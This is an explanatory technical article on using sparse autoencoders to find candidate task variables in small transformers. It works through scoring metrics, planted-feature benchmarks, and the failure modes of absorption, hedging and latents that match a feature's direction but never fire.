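# Sparse autoencoder features as candidate variables in small transformers: correlation, symmetric inputs and measurement errors

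## Sparse autoencoders, task variables and the scores that match them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the activations of another neural network as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An activation is a list of numbers that a network computes between its input and output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, use SAEs to break activations into parts that a person might be able to name. The dictionary's units are called latents. Each latent has a fixed direction in the space of the network's activations and an activation value, which is zero on most inputs.

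Nobody has a list of the quantities that a large language model tracks, so researchers usually judge what a latent means by reading the inputs that activate it. Small transformers, which share the architecture of current language models, allow a firmer test when they are trained on a game, a grammar or an arithmetic task. The rules of the task define quantities called task variables, such as the piece on a square or the depth of a bracket, which a short program can compute exactly for any input. A latent whose activation closely follows a task variable is called a candidate variable because it may be the model's own version of that quantity. Researchers must then use causal tests to check whether it is.

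In the strict sense, a feature is a property that the model itself represents. A latent may or may not capture such a property, but many papers call the latents "features", which assumes that they do.

### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, word fragments, or single moves in a game) and carries one vector for each token position through its layers. Each layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running total, called the residual stream, as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Reading and writing are linear, so whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, even if nothing downstream reads it.

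The coordinates of the stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect coordinate 17 to mean anything, and a search for variables has to consider directions in general.

How many directions could carry a meaning? A space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small trained networks can store more features than that, a phenomenon they call superposition. If feature $i$ has value $x_i$ and direction $W_i$, the activation is the sum

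$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + x_3 W_3 + \dots$$

and the directions $W_i$ only have to be nearly perpendicular. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. The price is interference: when one feature is active, a readout along a neighbouring direction shows a little of it too. Sparse features, which are absent on most inputs, rarely collide, so the price is low.

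Their simplest case has five features and two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the trained network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 shows up at about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the other two directions. A nonlinear step that cuts off negative and small positive values removes this noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes how this step also shrinks the true nonzero values in the trained toy models. A purely linear readout does worse, because recovering every combination of nonzero features requires a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of the number of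 those features.

Superposition also explains why single neurons make poor units of analysis. When there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features, which is called polysemanticity. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. A latent has exactly one direction, so such a feature may be spread over several latents, none of which represents it alone.

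### How a sparse autoencoder works

Write $x$ for one residual-stream vector with $d$ coordinates. An SAE with $n$ latents, where $n$ is usually several times $d$, first encodes the vector and then decodes it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The vector $z$ holds the $n$ activation values, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the latents' directions, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild $x$. Training adjusts all of these to lower the loss

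$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which for non-negative activations is their sum multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. It encourages sparsity, meaning that few latents are active at a time. Training could also reduce the penalty by making all activations tiny and all decoder columns long, so researchers commonly fix each column's length at one.

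The L1 penalty is a proxy for the number of active latents, known as $L_0$, which training is meant to limit. It penalises strong activations more than weak ones and so pulls every positive value towards zero. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) used a simpler rule for image data, keeping only the $k$ highest activities. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to language models. Its encoder is $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$, and because $k$ fixes the sparsity directly, the basic loss is just the reconstruction error. L1 and TopK SAEs both tend to accumulate dead latents, which never fire. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. They cut the share to 7% in an SAE of 16 million latents by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding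 an auxiliary loss that gets dead latents firing again.

A pass through a toy SAE takes only a few multiplications. Let the stream have two dimensions and the dictionary three directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with encoder rows equal to these directions and all offsets zero. The input is $x = (1.9, 2.3)$. Its dot products with the three directions are 1.9, 2.3 and $0.6 \times 1.9 + 0.8 \times 2.3 = 2.98$. A TopK encoder with $k = 1$ keeps only the largest, so $z = (0, 0, 2.98)$ and

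$$\hat{x} = 2.98 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.788, 2.384)$$

The miss is $(0.112, -0.084)$, with a squared length of 0.0196, and that is the loss.

An SAE with ReLU and the same weights would keep all three values and overshoot to $(3.688, 4.684)$, about twice the input. To set latents 1 and 2 to zero, it needs negative encoder offsets on them, say −2.5 each. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is then $0.0196 + 0.298 = 0.3176$. The L1 term causes shrinkage because training can still lower this loss by reducing the third activation from 2.98 to 2.93, which adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty.

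Low loss is a weak guide to what the model represents. In the same example, latents 1 and 2 together would rebuild $x$ exactly, as $1.9\,d_1 + 2.3\,d_2$, but their penalty alone would be 0.42, and using latent 3 gives a lower loss. So even if the model had stored two separate features along $d_1$ and $d_2$, both present on this input, the SAE would use latent 3 and show only one feature. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct perfectly without finding any structure.

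### Why researchers use rule-governed tasks

If the loss can't be used to tell whether an SAE has found the model's features, the test has to come from outside the SAE. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses board games for this. Its two models, one for Othello and one for chess, share a design with eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. The Othello model was trained on 20 million artificial games of random legal moves, and the chess model on 16 million human games. Both were trained only on lists of moves, without images of the board, yet the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Earlier work had also trained linear probes, simple classifiers fitted with labels, that read the board from both models' activations. Something in the residual stream therefore tracks the position,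 and anyone can work out the exact position by replaying the moves.

Karvonen and colleagues define a board state property as a function that takes a board and returns 0 or 1, such as whether there is a white knight on f3. Twelve kinds of chess piece on 64 squares give 768 such functions, and two colours of disc on Othello's 64 squares give 128. The correct value of each function can be computed at every move of every game without a human annotator.

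With a small transformer, the researcher knows the exact values of the task variables but still has to discover how the model stores them, if it does. With text, the researcher has to guess at the variables and approximate their values. In artificial data like that in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the researcher plants the features and so knows their directions and values, but no trained model produces the vectors.

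Even when variables can be computed exactly, researchers still have to choose which ones to compute. "White knight on f3" and "knight on f3 that belongs to the player to move" are different functions of the same game, and a model might represent only one of them. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are sensitive to the researcher's preconceptions. They also report that many of their latents reflect only the presence of certain tokens in the input.

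### Matching a latent to a variable

The procedure varies in detail from paper to paper, but in outline it runs like this.

1. Run the transformer on a large sample of inputs and record the residual stream at one layer, for every token position of interest. Karvonen and colleagues chose the sixth layer, where probes read the board accurately.
2. For each recorded vector, compute the task variable from the input and the rules. After the tenth move the value must describe the board as it stands after ten moves.
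3. Pass every vector through the SAE and score every latent against the variable.
4. Keep the latent with the highest score. This is the variable's best match.
5. Freeze the choice and score that latent again on inputs that played no part in the selection.

Scoring a latent as a yes/no detector requires a rule for when it counts as on. Karvonen and colleagues count it as on when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum in the data. They tried fractions from 0 to 0.9, and the best was typically 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The search selects this threshold, so it too must stay fixed in the final step. Gao and colleagues avoid a hard threshold. For each of 61 labelled classification tasks, they fit a one-variable logistic regression to each latent's value before TopK zeroes any values, and keep the latent with the lowest prediction error.

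The search can also start from the latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the planted feature whose direction is closest to the latent's decoder direction, then measure how well the latent's firing predicts that feature. A search that starts from the variables reports only the best latent for each variable and omits the thousands that are not the best match for any. Starting from the latents includes those in the average, but it is only possible when the true directions are known.

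Testing on held-out inputs guards against choosing a latent that fits only the peculiarities of one sample. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, picked latents with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. Held-out inputs don't help when two properties are correlated throughout the data. If a certain pawn move nearly always precedes a certain knight position in human games, a latent for the pawn move will predict the knight position just as well in the second 1,000 games as in the first. The best score among thousands of latents also needs to be compared with the best score a search of that size would find by chance, which requires a null baseline such as an untrained model.

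### The scores and their blind spots

Let $v$ be the task variable and $z$ the activation of one latent. The Pearson correlation divides their covariance by the product of their standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z, v)}{\mathrm{sd}(z)\,\mathrm{sd}(v)}$$

Correlation runs from −1 to 1, needs no threshold, and works for variables with many values, but it only measures linear relationships. Suppose bracket depth takes the values 1 to 5 equally often and a latent fires only at depth 3. The latent's correlation with depth is exactly zero, although it detects "depth is 3" without error. Correlation also falls when a perfect detector fires at varying strength. Suppose a yes/no variable is true half the time, and a latent is 0 whenever the variable is false and 1 or 3 with equal chance whenever it is true. The correlation between them is only 0.82.

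The other common scores apply to yes/no variables. With the latent reduced to on or off, four counts describe its record: true positives (TP, latent on and variable true), false positives (FP, on but false), false negatives (FN, off but true) and true negatives (TN, off and false). Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

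Precision is the share of the latent's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases in which the latent fires. Missed cases do not affect precision, and false alarms do not affect recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

F1 does not count true negatives, so it tends to be high when the variable is common. A latent that fires on every input has an F1 of 0.67 for a variable that holds on half of inputs and 0.95 for one that holds on 90%. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on performance measures for medical imaging, points out that precision and F1 both depend on how common positive cases are, and that F1 changes when the positive and negative classes are swapped. This makes F1 scores hard to compare between variables of very different frequency.

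In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) recommend the MCC over F1 because it is high only when all four confusion-matrix counts are good. The MCC equals the Pearson correlation between the on/off latent and the yes/no variable. The abbreviation can confuse readers of SAE papers because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use "MCC" for the mean correlation coefficient, the average cosine similarity between decoder directions and planted ones.

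AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* explains that the area is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Ties count as half, which matters for latents because most of their values are exactly zero. AUROC depends on the order of the activations but not their size. It also doesn't depend on how often the variable holds, which *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* counts as an advantage because a random guesser then scores 0.5 on any dataset. For rare variables, though, AUROC can make a latent look much better than it is. If a variable holds on 1% of inputs and a latent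 fires on all of those and on 5% of the rest, the AUROC is about 0.98, yet five out of six firings are false alarms.

### Three claims behind the word "monosemantic"

A latent is monosemantic if it responds to only one property. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) first claimed, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, that an SAE can find such units in a one-layer transformer. They trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of the model's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately, rather than on the residual stream. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. Their evidence helps separate three claims that people tend to confuse when they see one high score: that a latent predicts a variable, that it responds to nothing else, and that the model uses it.

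All the scores above measure prediction. For one latent that fires on Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 with a computed Arabic-script score, over 40 million tokens. Similar latents reached 0.80 for DNA sequences, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. They attribute most of the low base64 figure to their formula for detecting base64, which also counted hexadecimal strings, for which the SAE had a separate latent. When a task variable is known exactly, a low correlation can't be due to this kind of error in the formula.

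Testing whether a latent responds only to one variable requires looking at inputs where that variable is false. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is active, about 600 times its base rate. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when only their strongest examples are inspected. They therefore sampled evenly across the whole range of activation, and one of the team rated how interpretable each item was without knowing whether it was a latent or a neuron. The median neuron scored 0 and the median interval of latent activation scored 12, and they considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The gap is large, but it comes from a single rater and 162 units.

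Measuring exclusivity has not become routine since. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, find no consensus on how to define or measure monosemanticity. Some scores need concept labels, while others need a second network to judge whether the inputs that activate a latent are similar. Their own score, which they tested on image models, measures how much the sets of active latents overlap between pairs of inputs that activate the same latent.

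Observing activations cannot establish that the network uses a latent. An SAE is trained only on activations, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that its latents could in theory reflect structure in the data that has no bearing on the network's function. In a residual stream, for example, information written at the first layer can remain to the end without any later layer reading it. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activation and observe the output. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic latent's contribution, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and when they held a latent at a high value, the model generated text that fitted the latent's interpretation. They chose these latents because they were easy to analyse, so the results show that such latents exist but not how common they are.

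### Two worked examples

A latent can predict a property well without being exclusive to it. Suppose property A holds on 10% of inputs and an unrelated property B on 1%, never both at once, and a latent fires on every input that has either. Of 1,000 inputs, 100 have A, 10 have B, and the latent fires on 110. As a detector of A, it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 100/110, or 0.91, which gives an F1 of 0.95. The covariance is $0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.11 = 0.089$ and the standard deviations are 0.300 and 0.313, so the correlation is also 0.95. A researcher who had thought of A but not B would probably report a clean match, even though the latent has two meanings.

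The score would be similar on held-out data, because B is just as rare there. Scores based on the similarity of activating inputs would not help much either, because 83% of random pairs of inputs on which the latent fires are two A inputs. One can find B by collecting the false positives and checking whether they have something in common. A stronger response to B would lower the Pearson correlation but leave F1 unchanged, as long as the threshold stays at zero.

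In the second example, the latent fails in the opposite direction. The variable is true on half of all inputs, and the latent fires on a tenth of those and on no others. Precision is 1 because every firing is correct, but recall is 0.1. The covariance is $0.05 - 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.218, and the correlation is only 0.23.

| Case | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation | AUROC |
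|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for A or B, scored against A | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| The same latent, scored against B | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Latent for a tenth of a common variable | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

The A-or-B latent also looks like a good detector of B by AUROC (0.95), although ten out of every eleven of its firings are unrelated to B.

Latents like the one in the last row occur in practice. Gao and colleagues discuss one from earlier work that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". As a detector of the word "stop", it would be precise but miss most cases. A similar latent in a board game might detect a common arrangement of several pieces that includes a knight on f3. It would fire only when a knight is on f3, but not on most boards that have a knight there. Ten such latents, each covering a different tenth of the cases,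 would together identify the variable perfectly. A best-match search by correlation would instead choose a latent that fires on 80% of the true cases and 30% of the false ones, because its correlation is higher, at 0.50, even though more than a quarter of its firings are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues anticipated this problem. Alongside the best F1 for each variable (their coverage score), they report how well all the high-precision latents together recover the board.

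## Artificial data with planted features

In the simplest experiments with artificial data, the experimenter chooses directions $f_1, f_2, f_3, \dots$, decides which are present in each input and how strongly, and trains an SAE only on their weighted sums. These planted directions stand in for the model's features, so a mismatch between them and the SAE's latents cannot be due to a badly chosen task variable.

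Some experiments let a small network choose the directions. The toy model of superposition, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues found the pentagon, computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The input $x$ lists the values of all the features, most of them zero. The matrix $W$ maps $x$ to a shorter vector $h$, and the second step estimates $x$ from $h$. Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. The SAE is a separate network trained on $h$ afterwards.

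### Scoring recovery by direction

The usual score compares a latent's decoder direction $d_j$ with a planted direction $f_i$ by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(d_j, f_i) = \frac{d_j \cdot f_i}{\lVert d_j \rVert \, \lVert f_i \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between a latent's direction and the planted feature's direction is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Researchers commonly take the highest absolute value among all latents and count the feature as recovered if it exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.90 allows an angle of up to about 26 degrees.

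The resulting percentage depends on the matching rule. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) defines the feature recovery rate as the share of planted features that have at least one latent above the threshold, so one latent can count for two features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes the mean correlation coefficient, which is stricter because it pairs latents and features one to one, maximizing total similarity, before averaging. A separate score for firing matches each latent to the planted feature its activation correlates with best, then computes the F1.

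*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the decoder directions match the planted features best at a different number of active latents than the firing does. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that either will match. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), several SAEs explained about 70% of the variance while recovering almost none of the planted features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that SAEs generally miss some planted features unless the features are extremely sparse.

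### Combined features

Suppose every input has one shape, circle or square, and one colour, red or blue. A toy model with a two-dimensional $h$ can store the shapes as opposite ends of the horizontal axis and the colours as opposite ends of the vertical axis. A red circle is then the vector $(1, 1)$. Here too the L1 penalty is lower with one latent than with two. Separate latents for "red" and "circle" need a total activation of 2, while a single diagonal latent for "red circle" needs only $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) mention this problem in *Feature Hedging* and credit Demian Till with investigating it in 2024.

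Experiments with this kind of toy model agree with the arithmetic. When shape and colour always had equal strength, only one of five SAEs with the same settings had even a single latent along a planted direction. Changing the learning rate or penalty did not reliably fix this, nor did adding a loss term that discouraged similar decoder directions. When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly.

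Whether the SAEs failed is debatable. Critics replied that an SAE is trained only on the vectors $h$, and nothing in those vectors singles out the basis the experimenters had in mind. The critics are clearly right about the equal-strength data, where every vector lies on one of the two diagonals. "Red circle" therefore describes these data better than "red" plus "circle", and the experimenters conceded the point.

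The reply is weaker when the strengths vary independently. The vectors then fill a square, and their coordinates are statistically independent along the axes but not along the diagonals, so the data contain some trace of the planted basis. But the L1 penalty doesn't favor independent coordinates. For a pair of strengths $(a, b)$, the penalty is $a + b$ with latents along the axes and $\sqrt{2}\max(a, b)$ with latents along the diagonals. If both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the penalty is slightly lower along the diagonals on average, at 0.94 compared with 1 along the axes.

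In another dataset, three quarters of the inputs had only a shape or only a colour. Such inputs lie exactly on an axis, which gives the SAE direct evidence of the planted directions. The loss also now favours those directions, since the average penalty is 0.63 with latents along the axes and 0.77 with latents along the diagonals. More SAEs found the planted features, but not reliably. Both sets of latents can rebuild these data perfectly, so the remaining failures seem to come from not minimising the loss rather than from a loss that favours the wrong answer.

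In a rule-governed task, two variables that always occur together may reasonably share one latent. A researcher needs inputs that contain each variable without the other before calling the shared latent an error.

### Absorption

Features often form hierarchies, in which a specific feature occurs only where a general one does. The word "short" starts with S, and every board with a white knight on f3 has a white piece on f3. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that SAEs handle such pairs badly even when the features are perfectly linear and the dictionary has room for all of them.

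The experimenters planted four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. Then the experimenters let feature 1, the "child", occur only when feature 0, the "parent", was also present. The parent's latent kept exactly the right decoder direction but did not fire when the child was present. The child's latent still fired on those inputs, and its decoder direction became a mixture of the child and parent directions. In the paper's terms, the child's latent had absorbed the parent feature.

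A short calculation by Chanin and colleagues explains why training prefers this. Let $f_P$ and $f_C$ be the parent and child directions, perpendicular and of length one, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The two latents have these weights:

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $f_P - \delta f_C$ | $f_P$ |
| Child | $f_C$ | $f_C + \delta f_P$ |

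On an input with both features, the vector is $f_P + f_C$. The parent latent has activation $1 - \delta$ and the child latent 1, which gives

$$\hat{x} = (1 - \delta) f_P + (f_C + \delta f_P) = f_P + f_C$$

An input with only the parent activates only the parent latent, at 1. Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every value of $\delta$, and the penalty alone decides. If both features are present with probability $p_{\text{both}}$ and the parent alone with probability $p_{\text{alone}}$, the average sum of activations is

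$$p_{\text{both}}(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{alone}}$$

which is lowest at $\delta = 1$. With the rates of the toy experiment, 0.05 and 0.20, it falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The calculation lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one. If its length has to stay at one, the child latent must fire more strongly and the sum falls only to 0.27, but full absorption is still the cheapest choice.

Cosine similarity is a misleading measure of how accurately these latents detect their features. The parent latent has a cosine of 1 with its feature but misses a fifth of the cases (recall 0.80, F1 0.89). The child latent fires on exactly the right inputs (F1 of 1), but its direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with the child feature. A cosine threshold of 0.90 would therefore accept the parent latent and reject the child latent.

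Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied a little, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 on an input with both features at full strength, and did not fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both. The same pattern appeared without an L1 penalty in a slightly larger toy model with 12 features, where the SAE was a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the highest activations across a batch of inputs. Absorption frees one of the limited active slots, which the SAE can use to lower its reconstruction error.

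The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so supplied a similar amount of the S direction. Setting this latent to zero made the model worse at naming the first letter. It had little effect when Chanin and colleagues first removed the latent's component along the probe direction, so the harm came mainly from this absorbed component. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

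### Hedging

Widening the dictionary makes absorption worse, but narrowing it causes a different problem. *Feature Hedging* trains a single-latent SAE on two perpendicular features, so the SAE can represent only one of them. Ideally, the latent would track one feature and ignore the other. It did so when the features were independent, although the SAE's decoder offset included 0.2 of the ignored feature, matching the fraction of inputs that contained it.

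When the features were correlated, the latent mixed them. When the second feature occurred on a fifth of the inputs that had the first, and on no others, the latent's cosine with the second feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the first. When the features tended to avoid each other, the latent included a negative component of the second. A stronger L1 penalty did not remove the mixing in either case. It did remove it for two positively correlated features that could each occur alone, because a mixed latent would then fire on extra inputs. In that case, the mixture appeared at a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and vanished at 0.1.

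Reconstruction error is the cause. Take the paper's example in which 30% of inputs are $f_1$ and 10% are $f_1 + f_2$, and suppose the one latent has a direction at angle $\theta$ from $f_1$, with the encoder row equal to the decoder direction and no offsets. The expected squared error is

$$0.3 \sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A latent exactly along $f_1$ has an error of 0.100, all of it from missing $f_2$. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when the latent is 17 degrees from $f_1$, where $\tan 2\theta = 2/3$. Reconstructing both features slightly wrong gives a smaller error than reconstructing $f_1$ exactly and leaving out $f_2$. The optimal latent has a cosine of 0.96 with $f_1$, so it would pass a threshold of 0.90, and it is active exactly when $f_1$ is present. A researcher would see the contamination from $f_2$ when intervening, because adding the latent's direction to an activation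 also adds some of $f_2$.

With two latents for the two features, the SAEs recovered both the correlated and the anti-correlated pair, even at the low penalty. Hierarchical pairs are the exception, because adding latents replaces hedging with absorption. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suggest distinguishing the two by checking whether the encoder and decoder are distorted in the same way, which indicates hedging, or in different ways, which indicates absorption.

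To look for hedging in language models, they added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how much more the old decoder directions moved along the new ones than along random directions. Without hedging, this difference should be zero. It fell steeply as the SAEs grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but did not reach zero in any of them. In one case, adding a latent for style sheets in web pages removed a component from an older latent for the more general "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link style sheets and other files.

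One proposed compromise is the Matryoshka SAE, whose loss requires the first few latents to reconstruct the input by themselves, then a larger group, and so on. This discourages gaps in general latents, but the small inner groups behave like narrow SAEs and hedge. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, weighting the inner loss at 0.25 made the two distortions roughly cancel. When the children differed in frequency, no single weight made them cancel exactly.

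SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, combines these difficulties at larger scale. It has 16,384 planted features, 10,880 of them in hierarchies, in 768 dimensions, and the recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents. The best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, reached a mean F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.974. The SAEs therefore didn't isolate information that was available along linear directions. The Matching Pursuit SAE, which selects its latents one after another, had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on both the features' directions and when they fired. As the planted directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its recovery of the features got worse.

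The benchmark's dictionary is narrower than its list of features, so some hedging is built in. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this choice by arguing that SAEs for large language models are always too narrow. That may not hold for a small transformer trained on a game. Othello's 128 disc-and-square variables fit easily into a dictionary of several thousand latents, so absorption is probably the larger problem there, unless the model tracks many other variables that nobody has listed.

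### Latents with the right direction that never fire

In absorption, a latent fails to fire on some of the inputs where it should. Bal (2026) looked for latents that fire on none of the inputs where they should, in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a preprint by a single independent researcher.

Bal trained a toy model to compress 32 features into eight dimensions, with each feature absent 95% of the time and later features less important to the loss. The model dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations. A TopK SAE with $k = 4$ recovered all 22 features at a threshold of 0.90 in each of three training runs. With $k = 13$, the average share recovered was only 11%, about what 128 random directions in eight dimensions would achieve by chance, although the reconstruction error was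 about 34 times lower. An input contains between one and two features on average, so thirteen active latents can reconstruct it in many ways that don't use the planted directions.

The audit compared one SAE of each kind. For each of the 22 features, Bal took the latent with the highest unsigned cosine and presented 500 inputs containing only that feature. If the latent never fired, setting it to zero could not change the output, and Bal calls the match causally inert. If it did fire, Bal set its activation to zero and divided the drop in the feature's own output by the average change in the other outputs. This ratio, the ablation specificity, had a median of 169 for the SAE with $k = 4$ and zero for the one with $k = 13$.

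According to the abstract, up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 threshold in the degraded SAE are matched to inert latents, compared with 9% in the well-trained one. The 77% figure does not match the experiment, because it is 17 of all 22 best matches, whether or not they passed. At a recovery rate of 11%, only two or three of the 22 would have passed, and Bal identifies one inert match above the threshold, at a cosine of 0.92. The 9% figure is correct, because all 22 features passed in the well-trained SAE and two of their latents never fired.

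Bal later repeated the training with fully deterministic arithmetic, which gives a cleaner count.

| Audit | SAE | Features above the 0.90 bar | Latents that never fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $k = 4$ | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| First | $k = 13$ | about 11% | 17 of 22 best matches (77%) |
| Repeat | $k = 4$ | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Repeat | $k = 13$ | 18 of 22 | 3 of 18 recovered (17%) |

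Bal presents the repeat as an accidental robustness check that the main claim passed. That is true for the well-trained SAE, but the degraded SAE went from recovering about a tenth of the features to recovering 18 of 22, so the two audits tested quite different kinds of dictionary. The 17% is the better estimate of how often a recovered feature has an inert latent, though it rests on three cases. On a Windows computer, the same program found 19 recovered features and four inert latents, because one latent was so close to being selected that rounding differences determined whether it was.

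#### How the encoder can be silent

Cosine recovery looks only at the decoder, but the encoder, which has its own weights, determines when a latent fires.

One way for them to part company is competition. Suppose three latents have decoder directions $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, and the planted feature is $(1, 0)$. The first latent matches it with a cosine of exactly 1. But if the encoder gives the three latents scores of 0.3, 0.625 and 0.625 on this input, a TopK rule with $k = 2$ keeps only the second and third, and

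$$0.625 \times (0.8,\ 0.6) + 0.625 \times (0.8,\ -0.6) = (1,\ 0)$$

The reconstruction is already perfect, so making the first latent fire would not reduce the error. Bal attributes most of the 17 silent matches in the first audit to latents losing this kind of competition.

All five inert matches in the repeat came instead from antipodal pairs, which are two features that a toy model stores in opposite directions along one line. For features 1 and 8, the cosine between the directions was −0.9998. The SAE had a latent along the direction of feature 1, so its cosine with feature 8 was close to −1. Because the matching ignored the sign, the latent counted as an almost perfect match for both features. It fired every time feature 1 was present, but when feature 8 was present alone, the encoder's score was negative and ReLU set it to zero. Better training would only bring the unsigned cosine closer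 to 1. The five cases come from only three pairs of planted features, because two of the pairs appeared in both SAEs.

Setting these silent latents to a negative value, which the encoder can never produce, raised the output of the opposed feature 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the outputs of the other features. Bal concludes that a direction that is useless for monitoring a feature can still work well for steering it, which means changing the model's output by adding the direction to its activations.

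The antipodal cases arise partly because the matching rule ignores the sign of the cosine. Activations cannot be negative, so the SAE can't reconstruct feature 8 from a latent that points the opposite way. It must use other latents or reconstruct the feature badly. If one of those others had a cosine of +0.999 with feature 8, the rule would still select the opposed latent, whose cosine is −0.9997. A search restricted to positive cosines might then find an active latent for the feature. Bal proposes keeping the sign of every match and checking how often the latent fires when the feature is present, which takes a single pass through the encoder.

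Among latents that fired, those with a higher cosine tended to have a more specific effect. In the repeat, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of ablation specificity was 0.86 for the well-trained SAE and 0.47 for the degraded one. Cosine was therefore less informative for the degraded SAE, which needed checking more. This difference may not generalise, because the experiment used only two SAEs, with one training run each, and tested features only in isolation.

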